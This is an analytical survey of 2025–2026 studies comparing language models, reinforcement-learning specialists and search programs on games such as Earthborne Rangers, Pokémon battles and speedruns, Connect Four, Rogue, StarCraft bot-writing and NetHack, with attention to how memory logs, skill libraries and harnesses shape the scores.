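People mostly learn an unfamiliar game by replaying it, and Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers to see whether models can do the same. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The player has to discover the 21 objectives. The model gets the rules and a card catalogue, and it can keep notes that survive compaction.

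At the launch in July 2026, the models played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, even over 30 playthroughs. An experienced human player completed 20 objectives, far more than any of the models.

Much of the trouble came from a kind of damage called fatigue, which takes cards out of the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula:

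rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + f)

Here 24 is the size of the deck, f is the number of cards lost to fatigue per round, and the 1 is presumably the card a player uses each round anyway. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about 5.3 rounds, while an expert loses 0.6 and lasts 15. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, roughly halfway between the two, but lasted only 7.7 rounds. This is because the same reduction in f adds more rounds when f is already low, and the models did not reach the low values where the gains are largest.

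The models also explored very little. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may yield twice as many objectives as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. A written strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. As in TextQuests, much of the problem remained after the models were given the relevant knowledge.

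Those results are now out of date. Epoch later recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions. Thirteen stayed in the study, and the best completed all 21 objectives. GPT-6 Astra then worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel, as the best human player had. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the organisers banned the card in September to measure more than one clever idea. Leading models now average above the median person and occasionally match the best. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the people played before the ban.

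A model may score high because it started out better, not because it improved with practice. To isolate the effect of practice, Epoch compares a model that plays ten times with the same model when it gets only two playthroughs and has to do its best immediately. In both cases, Epoch counts the better of the last two scores. In July, the gain from practice was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two to three.

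In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's five objectives, unless Ou counts only the standard version. The comparison with humans is also imprecise if it uses Epoch's usual method, which measures people's progress from their own first two playthroughs. The players knew those playthroughs wouldn't count, so they may have scored slightly lower than they could have.

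The earlier Claude Fable 5 depended unusually heavily on context. Its score fell by 11.9 percentage points, or about two and a half objectives, when the harness compacted its context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with the earlier compaction. Epoch AI now gives Fable models a larger context allowance than other models.

An outside audit in July found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors wanted the harness to make models tidy their notes regularly. Epoch refused because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill it is testing. This is reasonable, but the early scores may therefore understate what the same models could have learned with more help.

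SpeedrunBench found a similar tendency not to explore. In SuperTux, a free game much like Super Mario Bros., models that improved a slow run of 9,498 frames shortened it to between 8,412 and 9,428. Most of the same models did about four to five times better when they had to find a route from scratch. Starting with a working route seems to have kept them from looking for a better one.

More feedback got the models unstuck. When Fujinuma and colleagues let models try up to 200 versions before committing to each change, DeepSeek V4 Pro cut the same slow run to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record on a level of Super Mario Land, after 220,000 trials over about 114 hours. With that many attempts, a language model works more like a search program than like a person who remembers earlier mistakes.

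## Direct comparisons of specialists and language models on the same task

The PokéAgent Challenge compares specialists and language models on the same task, which the Slay the Spire results do not. Karten and colleagues ran this competition from July to November 2025 for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. More than 100 teams entered language-model agents, reinforcement learners and search programs in two tracks, one for battles between agents and one for a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald.

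### Battles with hidden teams

The battles took place on a copy of Pokémon Showdown, a free website where people fight Pokémon battles without playing the rest of the game. Each player brings a team of six Pokémon. Every turn, both players secretly choose either a move or a switch to another team member, which gives each player about nine options. A battle usually lasts 20 to 100 turns. Chance affects whether attacks hit and how much damage they do.

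A player can't see an opposing Pokémon's moves or item until it uses them. Good players work out some of this from small clues. For example, the item Assault Vest stops its holder from using moves that do no damage, so a Pokémon that uses such a move can't be holding it.

The competition used the rules of the first and ninth generations of Pokémon games, the ninth having far more Pokémon and items. Showdown measures players' strength by GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Even the best human players score only between 74% and 90%, because luck decides some battles.

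### Metamon, a specialist trained on recorded battles

The organisers' own reinforcement-learning system, Metamon, learned from battles that people had already fought. Showdown has logs going back more than ten years, but they record only a spectator's view, which doesn't show either team in full. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reconstructs each player's view. It replays the log, uses statistics on popular teams to fill in details that the battle didn't reveal, and limits each player's record to what that player would have known. It discards battles that it can't reconstruct reliably. The first version of the dataset had 475,000 battles, each seen from both sides.

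A network that simply copied these players would also copy their mistakes. Metamon therefore trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates the reward Q(h, a) to expect from making move a after the battle history h. The advantage of a recorded move is

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − average Q of the moves the network itself would choose.

The best network in that paper learns to copy a recorded move only if A is above zero. It doesn't search ahead. The only opposing Pokémon in its input each turn is the active one, so it has to rely on earlier turns for information about the rest of the opposing team.

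Training on human battles alone produced an intermediate player. Grigsby and colleagues then had their agents fight each other with deliberately unusual teams and added those battles to the training data. GXE against people rose to between 64% and 80%, depending on the generation, which put the agent in the top 10% of active players.

Practising with odd teams turned out to be important. One version that practised against itself with realistic teams got much better at beating itself but improved only unevenly against people, whom it seemed to play as if they were copies of itself. Like language models, even the best specialists sometimes lost track in long battles and made senseless moves, especially against rare teams.

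### PokéLLMon and PokéChamp

PokéLLMon, which Hu, Huang and Liu released in 2024, is a much simpler agent. Its harness gives a language model a text description of the battle, along with facts about types and moves, and the model chooses an action. Grigsby and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o for 75 battles under the older rules and found it uncompetitive. Battles are longest under those rules, and Hu, Huang and Liu had already noticed that the agent planned ahead poorly.

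Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, put the language model inside a minimax search instead. Minimax assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply and picks the move with the best outcome in that case. For a search one turn deep, the choice is

best move = arg max over a of [ min over b of E[ V(x′) ] ],

where a is the agent's move, b is the opponent's reply, x′ is the resulting position, V is an estimate of how good that position is, and E averages over luck. A full search would have far too many branches. The language model cuts them down by suggesting a few sensible moves for each side, and it also supplies V, the score for the position where the search stops. Ordinary code calculates damage and simulates the turns.

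Karten, Nguyen and Jin tested several players against Abyssal, a rule-based bot:

| Player | Wins against Abyssal |
|---|---|
| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | 84% |
| PokéChamp with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model | 56% |
| Damage calculation one turn ahead, no language model | 44% |
| PokéLLMon with GPT-4o | 40% |
| Always the most powerful move | 16% |

A damage calculator did about as well as GPT-4o in PokéLLMon's harness. GPT-4o did far better when combined with search, and model size also affected performance.

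Smaller differences in these tests are less certain. Each pair of players fought at least 25 battles, and all the percentages in the table are multiples of four, which suggests exactly 25. PokéChamp with the small Llama model beat PokéLLMon with GPT-4o in 64% of their battles. If that means 16 wins out of 25, the true win rate could be from about 45% to 80%.

In September 2024, PokéChamp also played 50 battles against people. It ran out of time in about a third of them and won 76% of the rest, so it won roughly half overall. The claim that it belongs in the top 10% to 30% of players excludes its losses on time. It struggled against opponents who stalled or switched constantly, and people who knew they were facing PokéChamp learned to exploit this.

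### The battle results

Agents based on search and reinforcement learning took all the top places in the competition. Teams that built on the Metamon agents released by the organisers took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments. One of them, PA-Agent, won under the first-generation rules, taking the final by 50 battles to 28. Its developers first trained it only on human battles, then reduced these to 10% of the training data over six rounds.

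Foul Play, a search program, won 50 to 14 under the ninth-generation rules. It estimates what the opponent's team might contain, simulates many possible continuations, and searches the promising ones ten or more turns ahead. To reduce computation, it groups possible damage amounts mainly by whether they would knock out the target. As with AutoAscend in NetHack, much of its strength comes from game knowledge that a person wrote into the program.

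This ranking is a poor guide to how well language models can choose moves. Language-model agents often ran short of time and then either lost or fell back on a simpler method. The released Metamon agents also gave teams a good reason to choose reinforcement learning. Karten and colleagues' long-timer ladder removes most of the time pressure, but its ratings are easy to misread because the opponents differ. Gemini 3 Flash has a GXE of 71% against other language-model agents, while Metamon's newest agent has the same GXE against people under the ninth-generation rules.

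The specialists were still below the best humans overall, but a specialist bot announced in the forum post *Jaxcalibur* reached first place on the human ladder in another format, random battles, with a peak GXE of 95.3%. The website gives both players their teams in that format, so the bot doesn't have to design one. The bot can't play any other format.

### What other benchmarks say about battling

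Karten and colleagues also asked whether a language model's scores on ordinary benchmarks predict how well it battles. They used BenchPress, a table of 83 models' results on 49 benchmarks. Two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in the table, so most of it is redundant. Sixteen of the 83 models also had a battle rating.

Karten and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's scores and battle ratings, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.77, and the average, ignoring sign, was 0.45. The two factors explained only 27% of the variation in battle ratings. They conclude that battling is nearly unrelated to what standard benchmarks measure.

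That is too strong. If battling were unrelated to the benchmarks, the average with 16 models would be about 0.2 by chance, so 0.45 indicates a moderate relationship. With so few models, the 0.77 correlation is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.4 and 0.9, and it is also inflated because it is the best of 49 attempts.

Noise in the battle ratings, by contrast, lowers the correlations. Dividing each model's total cost on the long-timer ladder by its cost per game suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 played about 216 games but MiniMax M2.5 played only about 11. A win rate from 11 games has a standard error of around 15 percentage points. If the ratings are based on these games, some of the disagreement with other benchmarks comes from luck in battle.

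The result supports using battles to find out which of these models battles best, but it doesn't identify the skill that the other benchmarks miss. It also has no bearing on the reverse transfer gap, because BenchPress compares language models only with each other. Even if the other benchmarks predicted the models' ranking perfectly, every model could still lose to Metamon.

### The race to the first gym

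On the second track, agents had to play Pokémon Emerald from the start and beat Roxanne, the first gym leader. The route has 15 milestones. Six of the 22 teams with a valid entry finished.

| Player | Method | Time (h:mm:ss) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | Speedrunning | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz | Scripts by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
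| Average human | Ordinary play | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys | Language model with route-finding | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook | 2:04:29 |
| Organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash | Language model with sub-agents | About 2:24:00 on average |
| Organisers' harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Language model with sub-agents | 6:25:00 to 20:45:00 |

Heatz was more than twice as fast as Anthonys, the best entry that relied on a language model during play. But Anthonys was only about seven minutes slower than the average human. So in 2025 a language model with a good harness could get through this stretch at close to an ordinary person's pace. Anthonys's harness read the walkable squares from the game's memory, calculated routes, switched between prompts for seven phases of the journey, and detected when the player was stuck.

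Models without that kind of help got almost nowhere. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations with other characters. Karten and colleagues also gave game-playing tools to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are designed for writing software. These programs often misjudged their progress and lost track of what to do next, although the same models succeeded with the organisers' harness.

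Karten and colleagues call such a harness a prerequisite for any progress. That fairly described the models they tested, but Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots alone in June 2026.

The harness made a large difference even between agents that finished. Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than the Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' tests, and still beat their average time. Its guidebook listed where to go at each milestone and which Pokémon to choose, and included pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. The organisers had found that letting their own agent consult wikis sometimes hurt its performance, because it retrieved contradictory advice or advice for another version of the game.

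### How Heatz combined scripts and learning

Heatz, a one-person team, used a method called scripted policy distillation, which relied heavily on a language model before the race but not during it.

First, the language model split the route into subgoals and wrote code to check whether the agent had reached each one. Then, for each subgoal, it wrote a script that read the game state and chose actions, and that could query a small vision model about the screen. If a script failed, the language model read a short log of the attempt and revised either the script or the subgoal. It added route-finding algorithms to some scripts without being told to.

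Once all the scripts worked, Heatz trained neural networks to imitate them, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The networks at first followed the script's choice 10% of the time, and this share fell to zero during training. Because they started from play that already reached the goal, they didn't have to find distant rewards by pressing buttons at random, which had been a major obstacle for the agents in Pokémon Red. The finished networks ran faster than the scripts, and they also found shorter routes, avoided unnecessary battles and got through menus more quickly.

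The winner is therefore hard to classify, because it was a specialist during the race but got its first working strategy from a general model. The Hamburg PokéRunners show more clearly what reinforcement learning could do without a general model. They rewarded the agent for milestones, new places, healing and several other things, and found that any penalty made it too cautious to progress. They also had to join several small networks together, and little beyond basic movement carried over from one network to the next, even though all of them played the same game.

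### Time, steps and preparation

The game kept running while the agents were thinking, so a slow model lost time at every step. Heatz finished in a third of the time Deepest took, but Deepest needed fewer steps, 649 compared with 1,608. Heatz averaged 1.5 seconds per step and Deepest 11.5.

This doesn't show that Deepest played more efficiently, because its steps must have covered more ground. At 1.5 seconds per step, it would have finished in about 16 minutes, faster than the expert human, which is hardly plausible for an agent with a guidebook and an ordinary route. One call to its route-finding tool could probably send the commands for a whole walk, while Heatz's networks chose shorter movements. A fairer test would stop the clock during each model call and count only game time. The gap might then be smaller, but the published results don't separate computing time from playing time.

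The times also leave out the preparation behind all the leading entries. Heatz and the Hamburg team trained on this exact stretch of the game before being timed. The language-model teams didn't train their models, but they wrote phase-by-phase prompts and guidebooks for the same stretch.

The task's end point also favoured the specialists. Neither of the top two methods has a reported result beyond the first gym, whereas language models with various harnesses had finished the whole of Emerald by early 2026. A specialist was faster over the opening, but language models could complete more of the game.

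### How the models failed

Karten and colleagues describe a typical way of failing for each of four model families:

- **Claude:** a false statement got into the model's context, and the model acted on it for a long time.
- **Gemini:** the model went back and forth between two goals that conflicted.
- **GPT:** the model stuck to a poor plan for hours or even days.
- **Qwen:** the model kept recalculating damage and checking basic facts, such as whether water beats fire, while its time ran out.

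They also saw weaker models make one small mistake in a battle, then make more and lose when they could still have won.

A recorded battle between Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-14B shows the problem with Qwen. On turn 2, Gemma wrote a short assessment and used a move that strengthens later attacks. By turn 4, Qwen was writing long damage calculations. Someone who saw only the result would have attributed Qwen's loss to weak play.

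These descriptions help identify faults but are weak evidence for comparing the model families. Karten and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, and failures that last for days must come from long playthroughs, where the models had different harnesses. A harness that stores many notes gives false statements more chances to persist, whichever model wrote them. The models date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may fail differently.

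### A card game with equal information

The players in the Pokémon race received different information. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), a smaller study, removed that difference. It trained specialists for Exploding Kittens, a short two-player card game in which players draw from a shared deck and lose if they draw the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse card. Each specialist learned mainly by playing against earlier versions of itself and against opponents that didn't change during its training. Two language models then received the same information as the specialists, in words, with the same list of legal moves.

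Qwen3-30B won 10.5% of its games against 20 trained agents, and Gemma-4-31B won 13.3%. Both models followed the format reliably. Gemma named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen never did. Qwen won only half its games against an opponent that moved at random, while the trained agents won 86% to 94% of theirs.

One rule accounts for part of the difference. An Attack card makes the opponent take extra turns. A player who still has turns to take because of an Attack can play another, which passes all of those turns back and adds two more. The trained agents did this in 31.9% of their Attacks, Gemma in 3.7% and Qwen in 0.6%, although the prompt included the rule. Random play produced it about 6% of the time. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since a player can only do this after being attacked, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Similarly, GPT-4o tended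 to eat rotten food in NetHack even though it could correctly describe the food as dangerous.

The size of the gap also depended on how the specialist was trained. Agents that kept facing fixed opponents during training lost 7.3% of their games to the language models. Agents trained in the same way, but without a guaranteed share of games against fixed opponents, lost 14.8%. Although the first group did better against the language models, it finished near the bottom against other trained agents.

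Ananda Kumar tested two open models of moderate size, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Each run of the final stage of specialist training also took 1.25 million games, while the language models had only the rules and the current position.

### Connect Four and a search program

Strong language models can lose to a specialist even in a short game with no hidden information. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four against a tree search that ran 5,000 simulations per move. Each model played ten games and won none. The models lost after making about ten moves of their own on average, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. All three won every game against an opponent that moved at random.

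The three models won none of their thirty games, so their combined true win rate is probably below about 11%. Memory can't explain much of this, because the whole board is visible on every turn. The search program tries thousands of continuations, while the language models apparently couldn't reliably calculate even a few moves ahead. The same models played perfectly at Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, and almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe, so they could handle a small number of possibilities.

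Rada and Lisý also tested whether smaller models were just recalling tic-tac-toe positions. They disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers and try to hold three that add up to 15. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning combinations match the lines of tic-tac-toe. In a harder version, every number was 5 higher and the target was 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still chose an optimal move 99% of the time, although it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries. GPT-5 nano dropped from 88% to 79%. Recall therefore doesn't fully explain how these models play, but Rada and Lisý didn't disguise Connect Four, where the leading models failed.

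The harness also did not let the language models run code, which was their best tool for this task. Tree search for Connect Four is a short program that a current model could probably write.

### Rogue against the clock

*Leaderboard*, a page of experimental results from May 2026, reports the widest gap, but its test is the least reliable. It compares small language models with Rog-O-Matic, a program that plays Rogue slightly better than human experts. Rogue is the dungeon game that NetHack descends from. Each player had ten minutes to collect gold and played the same dungeon five times. Rog-O-Matic's best score was 923, and the highest score by a language model was 23, from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

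Rog-O-Matic's average score was about 91 times DeepSeek's, mostly because it played faster. It pressed an average of 4,783 keys per run, compared with DeepSeek's 213, and scored about four times as much per key. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of time in all five runs after at most 77 calls.

More time might not have closed the gap, because four of DeepSeek's five runs ended after its hero hadn't moved for 50 turns. Still, the 40-fold difference between the two best scores mainly reflects how fast the players press keys, and with only one dungeon and five runs, luck could have had a large effect on the result.

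### Language models as builders of specialists

Newer models can avoid slow play by writing a program that plays for them. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time war game. In the first version of the test, from September, the model could compile its code, play practice games and read reports on them. The finished bot then played without further help against bots written by people.

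By October, GPT-6 Astra was writing the best bots of any model tested, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*). Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 37% and 39% against the full field, which includes much weaker opponents.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong bots. Practice may have raised scores, or better models may have produced a working bot sooner and had more time for practice. The games took place on three small maps, which is easier than a real tournament.

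This compares programs rather than players, so slow replies and a full context window no longer limit the model during the game. The remaining difference is that the models worked for an hour, while the best human-written bots took far longer to develop. Giving the same models a week would show how much of the 7% is due to the deadline.

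## Experiments on memory, tools and action interfaces

Most comparisons so far changed both the model and the harness. A few 2026 studies keep the model fixed and change one part of the harness, which gives a better idea of how much of the reverse transfer gap comes from the model itself.

### A log of everything

PRO-LONG is the searchable log used in the 25.66% NetHack game mentioned earlier. Fox and colleagues start with a coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs. After every action, the harness records the agent's short plan, the action and what the game showed next in a text file, and it never summarises or deletes anything. To look up something from earlier in the game, the agent runs a text search on the file or writes a Python program to go through it.

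The log can get far too long to read in full, and in one puzzle game it passed 320,000 lines. The length does little harm because the agent reads only what its search returns. Whoever writes notes or summaries has to guess what will matter later, and keeping a log avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed wrong in Pokémon when it deleted its description of a boulder switch. A complete log would have kept the description, although Claude mostly saw pictures, which are harder to search than text.

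Fox and colleagues compare PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. This baseline can still save its own notes and programs, so it can already draw on much more than BALROG's standard agent, which has 16 observations.

In NetHack, each agent played "lifetimes" of five games in a row. It could send up to 30 actions at a time, and the harness stopped the batch early if the hero lost health, changed level or met a new monster. With PRO-LONG, the log carried over from one game to the next. The table shows the best BALROG progression in each lifetime, averaged over lifetimes.

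| Model | Lifetimes per version | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Both versions had five attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. Several lifetimes with the log started with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%. The best scored 40.8%, more than a hero gets for reaching dungeon level 15 or experience level 12.

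In the first game of a lifetime, when there was no earlier game to search, all the agents were weak and the log gave only a modest gain. GPT-5.6's 25.66% game was the best of ten first games, while GPT-6 Astra's leaderboard record was the best of five. GPT-5.6's prompt also warned against common mistakes, such as climbing the stairs out of the dungeon. These warnings make the comparison with the leaderboard less fair, but they don't explain the difference between Fox and colleagues' two agents, since both got them.

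A larger problem with treating the lifetimes as ordinary NetHack is that all five games start from the same random seed, the number from which the program generates the dungeon, and the prompt includes this information. The agent therefore returns to a dungeon it has at least partly explored, and the log may record where the stairs are or what killed it last time. The experiment shows that a model can use a record of its failures, but it doesn't separate general lessons, such as when to retreat, from knowledge of one map. Giving the agent a new dungeon for each game would separate them.

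### Which part of the log helps

Fox and colleagues did their more detailed tests on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It has 25 public games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent used, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

level score = min( (h / a)², 1.15 )

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. With GPT-5.5, the log raised the overall score from 24.0% to 41.2%.

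They then gave the agent with the log only some of its tools:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with all the tools and no log. Python made the biggest difference, probably because it is useful for more than searching the log. In a maze game where the agent controls two blocks, the model wrote a simulator of the rules and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. The model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In another game, the model ran its recorded actions through its simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong. The agent without the log could also write simulators,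 but it had no complete record to check them against.

The log also made the size of the context window less important. When Fox and colleagues had the harness compact the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, GPT-5.5 with the log scored 44.3%, slightly higher than at the larger limit, though the difference could be due to chance. Without the log, its score fell steadily as the limit was lowered. Kimi K3 showed the same pattern when its limit was cut from a million tokens to 100,000. A searchable log might also have prevented some of the harm that early compaction did to Claude Fable 5 in Earthborne Rangers, because the agent could have looked up what the summary left out.

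In a third test, the harness erased all the agent's notes and programs after every call. The score hardly changed when the agent had the full log (41.2% to 40.7%), but fell from 24.0% to 19.9% when it didn't, though the uncertainty ranges of those last two figures just touch. So the agent's notes and programs add little once it has the log.

The log did not help in some of the games. In two of them, the current board contains nearly all the information the player needs, and agents did well with or without the log. The log seems to help the model remember, as intended, rather than making it better at everything.

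Smaller experiments on memory often can't detect effects of this size. *AgenticSTS* (2026) tested versions of a harness with different parts turned on or off, using ten games of Slay the Spire for each version. Two versions without a layer of "triggered skills" won three and four games, and three versions with it won six each. The pooled win rates were 35% without the layer and 60% with it, but a difference that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 60 games per version.

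### Single commands or whole routines

Even throwing a javelin takes three commands in NetHack, and a language model that selects commands one at a time needs a separate call for each. With CodeHack, the library of programs in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, the model instead chooses a skill, such as exploring the level, fighting a nearby monster or leaving a shop, and a Python program sends the commands. The program stops when it has finished or can't continue, or when the hero loses health or a new enemy can reach her. The model then chooses again.

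The researchers wrote 78 skills for NetHack, drawing on human knowledge of the game. They tested 14 models with primitives only, with skills only, and with both. In all three conditions, the models received the same kind of observation, including a summary of the map so far, and played as a Valkyrie. Each model played 64 games per condition, except GPT-5, which played 32 because it was expensive.

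| Average over 14 models | Primitives | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Compared with primitives, skills nearly tripled progression and cut the average cost by 86%. GPT-5 dominates the cost averages, at $50.41 per game with primitives and $6.44 with skills, but the saving is still about 83% without it. Most of the saving comes from making about a fifth as many calls.

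The relative gain in progression is large, but 1.98% is still very early in the game. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and 3% with primitives, but its average progression with skills was only 4.64%. So skills got models past the opening, which primitives rarely did, but not much further.

Every model played with every set of actions, so these results also allow a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the harness. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.59% with skills, almost as much as GPT-5's 1.78% with primitives. For this part of the game, the skills were worth nearly as much as the difference between a small model and one of the leading models of 2025. But with skills, GPT-5 scored about three times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama family, the benefit grew with the size of the model. The smallest Llama got 1.7 times as deep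 with skills as with primitives, and the largest got three times as deep. A better model also seems to choose better among skills, so skills do more than compensate for a weak model.

### When the right skill is missing

No skill library covers everything that can happen in NetHack. To test the effect of missing skills, the researchers removed one group at a time and had Gemma 4 31B play with the rest. Performance fell most without the skills for exploring and using stairs. An agent with only skills could then barely make progress, while an agent that also had primitives usually lost less because it could still walk and take the stairs by itself.

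In one game, GPT-5 got into a vault, a sealed room full of gold, and a guard told the hero to drop her gold and follow him. CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold. The model called the skill for exploring, which did nothing, then used primitives to drop all 650 pieces and walk along the corridor, and went back to exploring. Before dropping the gold, it wasted steps opening and cancelling unrelated menus and walking north and back.

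A model given both kinds of action has to decide how to act as well as what to do. On average, this more than doubled the cost compared with skills alone and slightly reduced progression. A few models did better with both, but Gemma 3 12B's progression dropped from 0.89% to 0.13%, so the extra choice can hurt a weak model more than a missing skill does.

### Reinforcement learning with skills

The researchers also trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, by reinforcement learning in NetHack. The reward was the change in the game's own score. These are the averages of the two models before and after training:

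| Actions | Dungeon level | Progression |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | 1.13 to 1.50 | 0.21% to 1.74% |
| Skills | 2.47 to 5.18 | 1.54% to 3.91% |
| Both | 1.65 to 4.89 | 0.92% to 3.51% |

The paper's main result is that agents with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as agents with primitives. This figure is correct, but the difference is much smaller on other measures. The agents with skills gained only about 1.5 times as much progression and about 1.7 times as much game score, which was the training reward. The agents with primitives barely went deeper, so most of their progression must have come from experience levels. They probably learned to collect points by fighting near the surface.

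The comparison also gives each agent the same number of decisions, but one decision with a skill can cover many actions in the game, so the agents with skills saw more of NetHack during training. That is an advantage of skills, and the agents with skills also learned faster per hour of training. But because they saw more of the game, the 7.2 figure doesn't measure how much an agent learns from the same amount of play.

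Agents with both primitives and skills gained the most depth, partly because they started lower than agents with only skills. They gained 8.6 times as much as agents with only primitives. Training raised the share of skills in their replies from 41% to 78% in a typical game, and invalid replies became much rarer.

In another experiment, the researchers first had the two small models imitate 1,024 games that Gemma 4 31B had played with skills, then trained them by reinforcement learning. Qwen reached a progression of 5.25%, above its teacher's 3.21% and about level with GPT-5, which had no such training. Some of what the Llama model learned when trained on NetHack without imitation also carried over to the small levels of MiniHack, which is the same kind of game. Its average success there with skills rose from 56.5% to 61.8%, but it got worse at one task that involves finding and using a wand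 of death.

### Finding the way on a map of characters

Glyphbox, another NetHack harness, gives the model functions for finding routes and exploring automatically, lets it keep notes, and drops older observations from the context. Fox and colleagues report that its best game with GPT-5.2 reached dungeon level 10, which scores 12.56%. That was one game out of 37, so it is weak evidence of how the model usually did. For comparison, GPT-5 with CodeHack's skills reached at least level 8 in a quarter of its games.

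Glyphbox's developer saw the model make spatial errors despite this help. This may be partly because a language model reads the map as lines of text, so two vertically adjacent squares can be around 80 characters apart. Route-finding code avoids this problem when the hero only needs to walk somewhere. But the model still has to get the positions right when deciding where to stand in a fight or which way to throw something, unless the harness has code for that too.

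The coordinates in the Portal run and the position lists in lmgame-Bench removed similar difficulties, so a high score with such a harness doesn't show that the model can read the original map.

### Jev, a player that needed nearly everything

Jev shows how much a harness can help a weak player. It is a small decision model, not a language model. The harness gives it a list of options, and it estimates how good each one is. In September 2026 it finished Pokémon Red in under a week, for $1.65.

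Jev's harness read the game state from memory, calculated routes and followed a guide. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also advised Jev when it got stuck. Without such help, Jev couldn't leave the first town. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen admits that Jev only knew where to go next because it had a guide. He uses this to advertise his employer, Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software.

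Claude Opus 4.5 never finished the same game, but this doesn't show that Jev is the more capable model. In Hershey's harness, Claude had to navigate on its own, and most of its mistakes were in navigation. Jev mainly had to choose from short lists of sensible options that its harness provided.

Running the same harness with a program that picks from each list at random would be an easy way to show what Jev itself contributed. If the random player also finishes, Jev's success came almost entirely from the harness. The same control would help with other playthroughs where the harness does most of the planning, including those with language models.

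### Whether a harness counts

Some people think a harness hides a missing ability, while others see it as part of the agent, much as people use notes and maps. They disagree mostly about what a score should measure. There is no reason to take away an agent's tools when testing what it can get done, but evaluators who want to know whether a model can cope with a new situation need to know how much of the work a person did in advance.

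The most public version of this dispute was over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in March, says that the official leaderboard excludes results from harnesses designed for a specific domain. Those results go on a separate community leaderboard, and the paper warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need task-specific human guidance, because ordinary people can play these games without any. The Decoder's *arc agi 3 offers 2m to any ai that matches untrained humans* supports him with an example in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently see the board and send actions, so at least in that case the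 harness had supplied a strategy for one game that didn't help in the other. Two games are a small sample, though, and the second may have been harder.

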